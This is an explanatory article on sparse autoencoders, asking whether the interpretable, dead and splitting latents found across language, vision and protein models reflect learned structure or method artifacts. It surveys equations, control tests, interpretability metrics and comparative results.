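# Sparse autoencoders across language, vision, protein, tabular and reinforcement-learning models: real structure or artifacts of the method?

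## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what would make its findings an artifact?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger network to split them into parts that a person can describe. The larger network may be a language model, an image classifier or a model of protein sequences. For each input, one of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which the autoencoder rebuilds as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Ideally, each direction represents one property of the input, such as text in Arabic script. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain what a network does from its inner workings.

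Researchers developed the method mainly on language models and then applied it to other kinds of model. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) lists directions that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge in language models, to barbers and dog shadows in vision models, and to binding sites in protein models. Researchers keep finding that many directions are interpretable, some never respond to anything, and broad ones split into narrower ones when the autoencoder gets bigger. This may be because very different networks organise what they learn in a similar way, or because the autoencoder produces the same patterns whatever it decomposes. Each explanation could be true of some observations.

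### Activations and superposition

Each layer of a neural network takes in a vector (an ordered list of numbers), multiplies it by weights set in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new vector. The vector a layer outputs for one unit of input is called an activation. Language models produce one per token (a word or a piece of a word), vision models one per image patch, and protein models one per residue (an amino acid in the chain). *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used activations of 512 numbers each from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Pythia-70M is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and the activations came from its residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

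Interpreting an activation one coordinate, or neuron, at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers call such a neuron polysemantic and usually explain it with two hypotheses.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, not to a single coordinate. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation pushes the network's behaviour towards the concept. The strong version holds that every activation $x$ is roughly a weighted sum of such feature directions, $x \approx \sum_i a_i f_i$, while the weak version holds that only some concepts correspond to directions.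 In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find good support for the weak version and enough counterexamples to reject the strong one as a general law. One counterexample is the days of the week, which can lie on a circle in a plane.

Under the superposition hypothesis, a network also stores more features than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks on artificial data to see when networks use these extra directions. With five input features and two dimensions, a network whose features were often present kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, networks began to store extra ones as overlapping directions.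 The overlap causes interference, because reading off one feature picks up a little of the others, and a nonlinear step has to filter that out. Rare features seldom occur together, so they interfere little.

But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the counterexample of a network with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, A to D, each followed by its own next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can predict the next word exactly after A but must split its prediction evenly among three words otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss even though no directions overlap. Barez and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders can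 find interpretable directions where there is no superposition, so a successful decomposition does not prove the superposition hypothesis either.

### The equations, with a small example

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The usual sparse version has one hidden layer, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it as

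$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Its row in $W_{\text{enc}}$, the encoder direction, determines when it fires, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder direction, is what it contributes to the reconstruction. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary, which usually has more entries than the activation has dimensions. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. A latent is only a candidate for a feature, which is a property that the network is hypothesized to represent.

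Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values times a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most latents to zero. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. L0 measures the resulting sparsity as the average number of latents active on an input. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality as the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

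Suppose the activation is $x = (3, 4)$ and the dictionary holds three directions of length one: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Three directions in two dimensions leave many exact ways to rebuild $x$:

- $3d_1 + 4d_2$, where the latent values sum to 7;
- $1.5d_1 + 2d_2 + 2.5d_3$, where they sum to 6;
- $5d_3$, where they sum to 5.

The reconstruction error is zero in every case, so using $d_3$ alone gives the lowest loss because it has the lowest penalty. The penalty also shrinks $z$. With $\lambda = 1$ and only $d_3$ in use, the loss is $(5 - z)^2 + z$, which is smallest at $z = 4.5$ instead of 5. Gao and colleagues criticize L1 for this shrinkage. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise double $d_3$, halve $z$ and cut the penalty in half without making the code any sparser.

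Now suppose the studied network had computed two separate properties, with strengths 3 and 4, which often occur together. If the dictionary contains $d_3$, the loss is still lowest when the autoencoder represents them as one combined property of strength 5, and nothing in the reconstruction reveals the mistake. Barez and colleagues discuss this as a problem of identifiability, which concerns whether training recovers the directions that generated the data, apart from their order and scale, or just one of several decompositions that fit. Classical theory guarantees recovery when the true directions are close to perpendicular. In the example, $d_3$ and $d_2$ are far from perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Barez and colleagues think such heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models.

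### Other ways to enforce sparsity

The main variants differ in how they set latents to zero. Let $a = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$ be the encoder's output before this step. If the encoder in the example uses the decoder's own directions and no offsets, $a = (3, 4, 5)$. A plain ReLU keeps all three values, so the reconstruction is $(6, 8)$, twice the input, until training adjusts the encoder.

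A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest entries of $a$ and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 1$ it keeps the 5 and rebuilds $x$ exactly. It needs no L1 penalty, so the values it keeps do not shrink, and the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing $k$. BatchTopK keeps the $Bk$ largest values across a batch of $B$ inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\tau_i$:

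$$z_i = a_i \, H(a_i - \tau_i).$$

Here $H$ is a step function, equal to 1 for positive numbers and 0 for all others, so a latent keeps its full value if it is above the threshold and is set to zero otherwise.

A threshold of 4.5 on every latent would again leave only the 5, at full strength. JumpReLU training penalises the number of active latents directly. That number has no usable gradient, so training uses an approximate one. Gated autoencoders use one set of weights to determine whether a latent is active and another to determine how strongly.

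Even with these devices, a sparse autoencoder can score well on reconstruction and sparsity without finding meaningful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with a single active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still have no structure of interest. In two dimensions, for example, a dictionary with one direction at every angle needs only one latent to reconstruct each point.

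### Where the method came from

Sparse coding is much older than its use on language models. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field trained 192 directions to reconstruct 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest, penalizing both reconstruction error and activity spread over many directions. Most of the directions became small oriented edge detectors, much like the cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges.

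Those pixels did not come from a trained network. Olshausen and Field wrote that the result should not be surprising, since it reflects the localised, oriented structures in natural images. To check what the method contributed by itself, they measured kurtosis, which is high when most values sit near zero and a few are large. It was 20 with the learned directions, but it was already 7 with random directions, before any training, because the step that computes the code pushes small values towards zero. So in the method's founding experiment, some of the sparsity came from the procedure rather than the data.

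Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for every input. A sparse autoencoder instead uses a single pass through an encoder, which takes less computation but is less precise. Early versions also worked on raw images. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, mention autoencoders from the early 2010s that found edges in pictures such as handwritten digits. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the Pythia language models, and Bricken and colleagues trained them on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer. In 2024 Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

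Bricken and colleagues chose sparse autoencoders over stronger algorithms partly because sparse autoencoders need less computation. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the network itself cannot extract. A sparse autoencoder resembles one of the network's own layers, so the next layer could probably extract the same features. This argument is sensible, but it limits only one kind of error, because a weak method could still settle on the wrong directions.

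Three terms recur in every domain. A latent is monosemantic if the inputs that activate it share one describable property. A common check is to have a language model describe the latent, then test how well the description predicts which inputs activate it. A latent is dead if no input in a large sample activates it; Gao and colleagues use a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead latents waste part of the dictionary, and their number depends partly on initialization and training. Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text, a way of writing binary data in letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 latents, and three that each covered part of it in a dictionary of 4,096.

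### Three meanings of "transfer"

Researchers who say that sparse autoencoders transfer from language to other domains may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence.

When researchers say that sparse autoencoders transfer to a new field, they often mean that the same phenomena recur. Someone reuses only the method, training a new autoencoder from scratch on a protein model, and again sees interpretable latents, dead latents and feature splitting.

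A second claim is that models of different modalities contain the same concepts, so that a language model and an image model might each have a latent that responds to dogs. This is a version of what Barez and colleagues call universality. They distinguish a weak form, in which models arrive at similar computations, from a strong form, in which their internal representations converge, and they find less support for the strong form. The claim hardly makes sense for some pairs of models. A protein model would have no latent for dogs, for example, but its latents may split and die just as a language model's do.

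The third claim is that a trained dictionary also works on another model, or on a new kind of input to the same model. This is the most useful kind of transfer in practice, and between models it is also the most fragile. A dictionary is a list of vectors in the coordinates of one layer of one network. No operation in the residual stream singles out particular axes, so two networks could represent the same concepts in directions that are rotated relative to each other, and one network's dictionary would then fail on the other. Such a failure is therefore little evidence about whether the networks share concepts.

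### Four causes of the same finding

Recurrence of the phenomena is the commonest observation and the hardest to interpret, because at least four things could produce it.

A network may have learned the structure that a sparse autoencoder finds in it. In that case, training led the network to store features as sparse, overlapping directions, which the autoencoder recovers. Most reports of interpretable latents suggest this interpretation.

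The sparse structure that an autoencoder finds may already exist in the input data. Peng and colleagues justify sparsity by noting that a dataset spans many concepts while a single sentence or image contains few, which is true of text and images before any network processes them. If a layer passes its input along largely unchanged, an autoencoder on that layer will find the input's sparse structure. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the interesting latents could in theory be "merely artifacts of dataset correlations projected into a different space". Such latents would describe the dataset correctly but reveal nothing about what the network had learned.

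A model's architecture may also explain some findings. A ReLU that acts on each coordinate separately makes the coordinate axes special before training begins. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer in a one-layer transformer whose output depends almost linearly on that layer, and they acknowledge that this makes linear features more likely there than in deeper models. Two fields may therefore share findings only because both use transformers.

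Finally, a finding may come from the autoencoder's objective. The loss favors codes with few active latents whether or not the network works that way, as the combined property of strength 5 showed. The encoder adds further assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues prove that each ReLU or JumpReLU latent can respond only on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so these latents suit concepts that such a boundary can separate. TopK latents suit concepts that differ in angle and need equal numbers of dimensions.

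Only a finding with the last cause is an artifact in the strict sense, meaning that the decomposition method or its settings would produce it whatever the network had learned. A finding that comes from the data or the architecture isn't evidence of learned structure either, and a paper that presents it as such is wrong for a different reason. Findings from the same experiment can have different causes. For example, the share of dead latents might depend entirely on training settings while the remaining latents track something real.

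Finding the same result in several domains does not show whether it is real structure or an artifact, however many domains it appears in, because both explanations predict it equally well. Moving from text to proteins to game-playing agents changes the data, the task and sometimes the architecture, while the autoencoder and its loss stay roughly the same, which makes the method an obvious possible cause of any result that recurs. But the result would also recur if trained networks everywhere use superposition.

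### Tests that can tell the causes apart

What helps is an experiment that removes one possible cause and leaves the others in place.

| Test | What the researcher changes | What stays | Which cause it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The learned weights | Data, architecture, objective | Learned structure |
| Randomised dictionary | The autoencoder's learned directions | Network, data, scoring method | Objective, and the scores themselves |
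| Repeated training runs | The seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights | Everything else | Objective: does it have one answer? |
| Synthetic data | Network and natural data, in favour of known features | Objective | Objective: does it find the truth? |
| Matching between models | The network, sometimes its architecture or modality | Matched inputs, objective | Learned structure, architecture |

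For the untrained network, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their transformer, which keeps the distribution of weights but destroys their arrangement. A finding that disappears in the shuffled network depended on training, but one that persists could still come from the data, the architecture or the objective. Separating the effect of the data from the other two would take another control, such as feeding the shuffled network unstructured input.

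Another kind of control randomises part of the autoencoder's dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) propose three versions in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*: one freezes the decoder directions at random values, one freezes the encoder directions at random values, and one trains the decoder directions but keeps each within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random start. If such a dictionary scores as well as a fully trained one, the score cannot show that training found the right directions. The network may still contain real structure, because even random directions are applied to activations from a trained network.

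Synthetic data let researchers compare an autoencoder's latents with the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generate vectors of 100 numbers by adding up, on average, 20 of 3,200 known random directions. They train autoencoders with 3,200 latents on these vectors and look for the latent closest to each true direction. This tests the training objective separately from any model the autoencoder might be used to interpret. However, nobody knows how closely real activations resemble such sums, and the synthetic features occur independently of one another, unlike real ones.

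Repeated runs and matching both test for agreement, which is easy to overrate. If two seeds give different dictionaries for the same activations, some of the directions depend on the random start. Getting the same dictionary twice shows that the directions are reproducible, but a biased method can produce the same artifacts in every run. Bricken and colleagues allow for this when they say that latents recurring in two separately trained transformers are not just artifacts of dictionary learning, or that if they are, the process creates them consistently. Both transformers were also trained on the same text, so the data could be the cause. A match between networks with different architectures is better evidence, because it makes architecture an unlikely source.

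Interventions provide a different kind of evidence, because the autoencoder receives only the activations of one layer and no information about how the rest of the network uses them. Bricken and colleagues argue that if deleting a latent for Arabic script makes the network worse at predicting Arabic script, the effect must reflect the network and not the data alone. This argument holds for the individual latent, but it does not show that the dictionary split the activation into the right parts. In the two-dimensional example, removing $5d_3$ would disrupt both of the original properties, and the effect would still look sensible. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also run an intervention test on their random dictionaries.

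## How is interpretability measured, and what are the rates in language and vision models?

Researchers test whether a latent is interpretable by having a language model describe it and then testing the description, by comparing the inputs that activate it, by checking it against human labels, or by writing new inputs and seeing whether it activates. A latent can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim like "70% of latents are interpretable" means little unless we know the test and the pass mark.

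### Testing a description

In automated scoring, one language model describes a latent, and a second, the judge, predicts from the description where the latent fires. *C²R* (2026), a paper on reducing feature splitting, follows a typical procedure. It sampled 128 latents from each autoencoder and recorded their activations over 2 million tokens. The describing model read 15 samples for each latent, and the judge made predictions for 15 others. The judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with human annotators 97.3% of the time.

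Two common versions of the test come from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). In detection, the judge reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the latent. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the description. For a latent described as "the tight end position in American football", the judge should accept marks around "tight end" and reject marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence on football coaches. Fuzzing is meant to be stricter, because a description that captures only the topic of a passage can still do well in detection. For both tests, *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses 50 activating passages, taken from ten levels of activation strength, and 50 random passages, all 32 tokens long.

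The choice of passages matters most for rare latents. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a latent that fires on about 0.01% of tokens, when the text mentions either Socrates or Los Angeles. A random sample of text will probably mention neither, so a judge that always answers "does not fire" would be right on every passage, even if the description covers only Socrates. Taking half the passages from those that activate the latent solves this.

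Yes-or-no tests also don't measure how strongly a latent fires. Zhang and Wang instead give the judge three passages with low, medium and high activation, and count the answer as correct only if it ranks all three correctly. Random guessing succeeds one time in six. They tested this on 80 synthetic features, each with a correct description and a false one that swapped the high and medium cases. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

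### Comparing the images that activate a latent

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, do without a description. Their Monosemanticity Score is high if the images that activate a latent resemble one another according to a separate image model. They studied CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, and measured resemblance with DINOv2, which learned from images alone. The calculation has three steps:

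1. DINOv2 turns every image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of images $n$ and $m$.
2. The latent's activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which gives each image a weight $a_n$.
3. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, with each pair weighted by the product of its two activations:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}.$$

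The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs, which would keep the score of every rarely active latent near zero, but the paper reports scores above 0.9. The weighted average above matches the paper's verbal description.

Suppose two koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to a photograph of a hockey game. A latent that fires only on the koalas scores 0.9. If it also fires on the hockey game at a fifth of full strength, the score drops to 0.67.

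To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people two grids of 16 images, each with the top images for one neuron or latent, and asked which grid looked more alike. Over 1,000 questions, people agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7%, close to chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. This shows that the score tracks visual similarity as people see it, but not that the latent stands for a concept the network uses.

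Sparsity itself also raises the score. A raw neuron has a nonzero value for almost every image, so after rescaling nearly the whole dataset counts towards its score, which ends up close to the similarity of unrelated images. The best raw neuron in each CLIP layer that Pach and colleagues tested scored 0.01. The best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86 in a dictionary no wider than the layer, and reached 1.00 in one 64 times as wide. However, a wider dictionary has more chances to produce a high maximum. Across all latents in CLIP's last layer, scores rose until the dictionary was four times as wide as the layer, then fell. In the widest dictionaries, they were lower than in a dictionary no wider than the layer.

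The choice of image model also affects the result. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that the average similarity between two images is 0.52 with CLIP but only 0.07 with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. A latent that fires on random images would therefore score about 0.5 with CLIP. Filus and Pokuciński propose comparing images by which other latents they activate. This reduces the differences between models, but it makes the measure depend on the dictionary it is supposed to evaluate.

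### Checking against labels

When people have labelled the inputs, researchers can treat a latent as a detector for a label. Precision (P) is the share of inputs activating the latent that have the label, and recall (R) is the share of inputs with the label that activate the latent. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 passages mention dogs. A latent fires on 100 passages, and 90 of those mention dogs. Its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.45 and its F1 is 0.60. If the annotators had recorded only "animal", that label would fit 600 of the same passages, including 95 of the latent's 100. The same latent's precision would rise to 0.95, but its recall would fall to 0.16 and its F1 to 0.27.

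*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) acknowledges that in vision models, the match between latents and annotated concepts can only be as good as the labels and their level of detail. The paper also tests whether the matched latents respond in the right direction when an image is edited to change one attribute. Larger dictionaries sometimes did worse on this test, and moderate sizes gave the best balance.

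### Checking new inputs

The dog latent misses more than half of the passages about dogs, but looking at its activations would not reveal that. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for such misses. They give a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and have it write ten new ones with the same properties. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate the latent. They don't give the model a description of the latent, because a vague one would produce unsuitable passages and make the latent seem less sensitive than it is.

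The test used a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Of 1,347 latents with an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the passages did not explain these failures. Human annotators, who did not know where each text came from, rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

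Low sensitivity occurs but is uncommon among the high-scoring latents that Tian and colleagues could test. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, across seven types of autoencoder. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general latent stays off whenever a more specific one fires.

### Why the percentages are not on one scale

The dog latent gives a different result on each test:

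| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Detection, 50 activating and 50 other passages | about 94% correct |
| Precision for "dog" | 0.90 |
| Recall for "dog" | 0.45 |
| F1 for "dog" | 0.60 |
| F1 for "animal" | 0.27 |

The detection score is high because only about 1% of the passages that do not activate the latent mention dogs, so the judge rarely predicts an activation wrongly. With a pass mark of 0.7, the latent counts as interpretable by detection and precision but not by recall or F1.

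The choice of pass mark can considerably change the share of latents counted as interpretable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests latents from a model of protein structure by asking a judge to find the one intruder among five examples, where guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The judge did significantly better than chance, at the 5% level, on 61 of 141 latents (43%). But about seven of the 141 would pass at that level by luck, and the paper counts only latents with an accuracy of at least 50%. The sample also came from a middle-to-low band of activation frequency, after an earlier attempt at high frequencies found almost no clearly interpretable latents.

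The choice of denominator can matter even more. Tian and colleagues began with 10,000 latents and dropped those that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples, as well as those that often stopped firing when the text around an example was cut. Of the 2,061 that remained, 1,347 scored 0.9 or more, which is 65% of the latents they tested but only 13% of those they sampled. Some of the excluded latents are interpretable, so 13% is a minimum. A paper that drops dead and rare latents before scoring will report a much higher rate than one that counts them as failures, even if the two dictionaries are equally good. Comparing a percentage from a protein model with one from a language model therefore requires the same test, pass mark and treatment of dead latents, and labels of similar detail if the test uses them.

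### Rates in language models

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for language-model autoencoders, by running each test five times with different seeds on a dictionary of 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. The automated interpretability score averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports average detection scores of 0.655 to 0.688 for the much smaller Pythia-160M, depending on the text collection, where 0.5 is chance. The models, dictionaries and scoring procedures all differ, so the gap doesn't show that Gemma's latents are clearer.

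These averages are steady, but scores for individual latents are not. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the same latent's score under different conditions. For detection on Pythia-160M, the ratio was 0.18 when only the random draw of passages changed, and the ten best latents in one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best in another. Rewording the descriptions reduced reliability less, with a ratio of 0.82. Fuzzing is supposed to be the stricter test, but it was unreliable even under rewording, with a ratio of 0.24.

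This makes it hard to say which type of autoencoder is more interpretable. When the judge predicted activation strength at each token, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in scores on Pythia-160M, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Chanin had the same difficulty comparing four variants of one design, each trained from three seeds. On several benchmarks, a different variant scored best with each seed.

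Because a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, Chanin also trained autoencoders on synthetic activations with known features. One SAEBench test, Spurious Correlation Removal, deletes the latents linked to an irrelevant attribute and measures how much less a classifier then relies on that attribute. A perfect dictionary, built from the true features, did worse on this test than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. Targeted Probe Perturbation, which checks whether deleting latents harms one classifier but not the others, had almost no correlation with true quality at its usual setting. Chanin recommends dropping both tests. The most reliable test he found trains simple classifiers on a few latents at a time, across 113 labelled datasets.

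This check could not be applied to automated interpretability scores, the most widely quoted measure, because synthetic features have no meaning for a language model to describe. The scores have therefore not been validated against known features, and Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries do nearly as well on them as fully trained ones.

Averages over latents also count a latent that hardly contributes to the reconstruction as much as one that contributes a lot. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 autoencoders and sorted latents by their average share of the total activation. On the ranking test, the top quarter scored 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. The difference is small, and about a third of the autoencoders did not show it. It was larger for BatchTopK, where the top quarter scored 61.5% and the bottom quarter 69.9%, and not significant for Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders.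 The pattern also appeared in 210 autoencoders trained on synthetic data, where known features replaced the language-model judge, so the judge alone doesn't explain it. The latents that matter most for the reconstruction seem to be somewhat harder to interpret than a plain average suggests.

Sparse autoencoders look better when compared with raw neurons. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) took the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech in Gemma 2 2B. All four shared about 38% of the most active neurons, but only about 18% of the most active latents in a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 latents. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how well each unit's activation strengths separate the categories. For parts of speech, the average was 0.34 for neurons, 0.54 for the autoencoder with 16,000 latents and 0.60 for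 one with 65,000. Some of this gain may be automatic, because a unit that fires for only one category scores 1 by definition, and a rarely active latent can easily meet that condition.

### Editing latents in vision models

In vision, some of the most direct evidence comes from changing a latent and observing what the model does. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained dictionaries of 24,576 latents on image patches from CLIP and DINOv2. To edit a patch, they changed a latent's value from $z_i$ to $z_i'$, decoded the result and added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The missing part cancels out, so the edited activation is

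$$x' = x + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction. The outcome therefore doesn't depend on how well the autoencoder reconstructs the patch.

In one example, a classifier using CLIP's activations identified a blue jay. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a latent for blue feathers, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They also suppressed a sand latent in every patch of a beach image. A patch-level classifier then labeled the sandy areas "earth, ground" or "water", and its labels for other patches hardly changed.

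These edits show that some directions affect the output in the way their top images suggest. But Stevens and colleagues chose the examples by hand and reported no overall success rate, so the examples don't show how many of the 24,576 latents would work as well.

They also compared what CLIP and DINOv2 had learned. One CLIP latent fired on Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest DINOv2 latent responded to some of the same pictures, but images of lamps activated it most. Stevens and colleagues conclude that training with captions gives CLIP cultural concepts that DINOv2 lacks. That is plausible, but a concept missing from one dictionary may still be present in the network, and a dictionary from another training run might have included it.

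### Classification and steering

If latents capture general properties of images, a classifier that uses them might classify unfamiliar images more accurately. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained one linear classifier on a model's original output for ordinary ImageNet photographs and another on the latents for the same photographs. They tested both on four other sets of images. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, first with the original output and then with the latents. The averages are calculated from the paper's figures.

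| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
| Pencil sketches | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| Deliberately hard photographs | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |
| Average | 67.6 → 66.7 | 55.8 → 55.4 | 32.4 → 29.4 |

Using the latents raised accuracy in only five of the twelve comparisons and lowered average accuracy for all three models, although Olson and colleagues conclude that the latents improve generalisation. ResNet, an older type of network trained only on ImageNet, lost accuracy on every dataset. The results suggest that sparsity affects accuracy, for better or worse, because an autoencoder with no sparsity penalty performed about as well as the original output.

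The same team used latents to steer Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. They strengthened one latent at a time in the part of the model that processes the prompt, then used a second model to label the attribute that had changed, such as "elderly" or "neon". On a CLIP-based measure, the steered images had a similarity of 0.228 to the prompt with the attribute added and 0.216 to the original prompt. This difference was statistically significant over 100 cases, but it was much smaller than the drop in similarity to the original prompt, from 0.264 without steering to 0.216 with it. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, steering was considerably harder and many latents had no clear meaning.

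### Comparison with simpler decompositions

Simpler methods can also split activations into parts. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions that capture as much variation as possible. K-means represents each activation by the centre of its cluster. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SemiNMF) represents each activation as a sum of directions with nonnegative weights, but has no sparsity penalty.

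Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared all of these on patches from DINOv3. They fitted each method to ImageNet without labels, then looked for the object classes in ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with objects labelled by people. For each class, they picked the single latent, component or cluster that predicted it best.

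Average precision measures how near the top the labelled patches fall when all patches are ranked by a latent's activation. Purity is the share of a latent's 16 strongest patches that belong to one class. Coverage is the share of classes for which the best latent has an average precision of at least 0.3. A Matryoshka autoencoder, the last entry in the table, is also trained to reconstruct the input activation from its first few latents alone, which encourages those latents to be general.

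| Method | Active units | Reconstruction error | Mean average precision | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 0.508 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 256 | 0.288 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 7.9% |
| SemiNMF | 256 | 0.298 | 0.088 | 0.696 | 7.9% |
| ReLU autoencoder | 379 | 0.166 | 0.224 | 0.748 | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder with TopK | 64 | 0.207 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 57.6% |

Sparse autoencoders score clearly higher on average precision and coverage. On purity, k-means beats both autoencoders in the table, and a Matryoshka version without TopK scores 0.808, only slightly above k-means. This is probably because k-means divided the patches among 16,384 clusters. A cluster can be very pure and still contain only a small part of a class like "person", so its recall is low.

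The comparison with PCA is not quite even, because PCA had 256 components and the autoencoders had 16,384 latents, and a larger pool makes a good match more likely. But pool size can't be the whole explanation, since k-means had as many clusters as the autoencoders had latents and covered the fewest classes.

The network studied affected coverage as much as the method did. When Beattie and colleagues applied the Matryoshka TopK procedure to Perception Encoder, an image model trained with captions, coverage dropped from 57.6% to 9.2%, although the reconstruction error was lower. The images and labels were the same, and the training procedure was nearly the same. So neither the autoencoder nor the data produces high coverage by itself, though the choice of layer may explain part of the drop.

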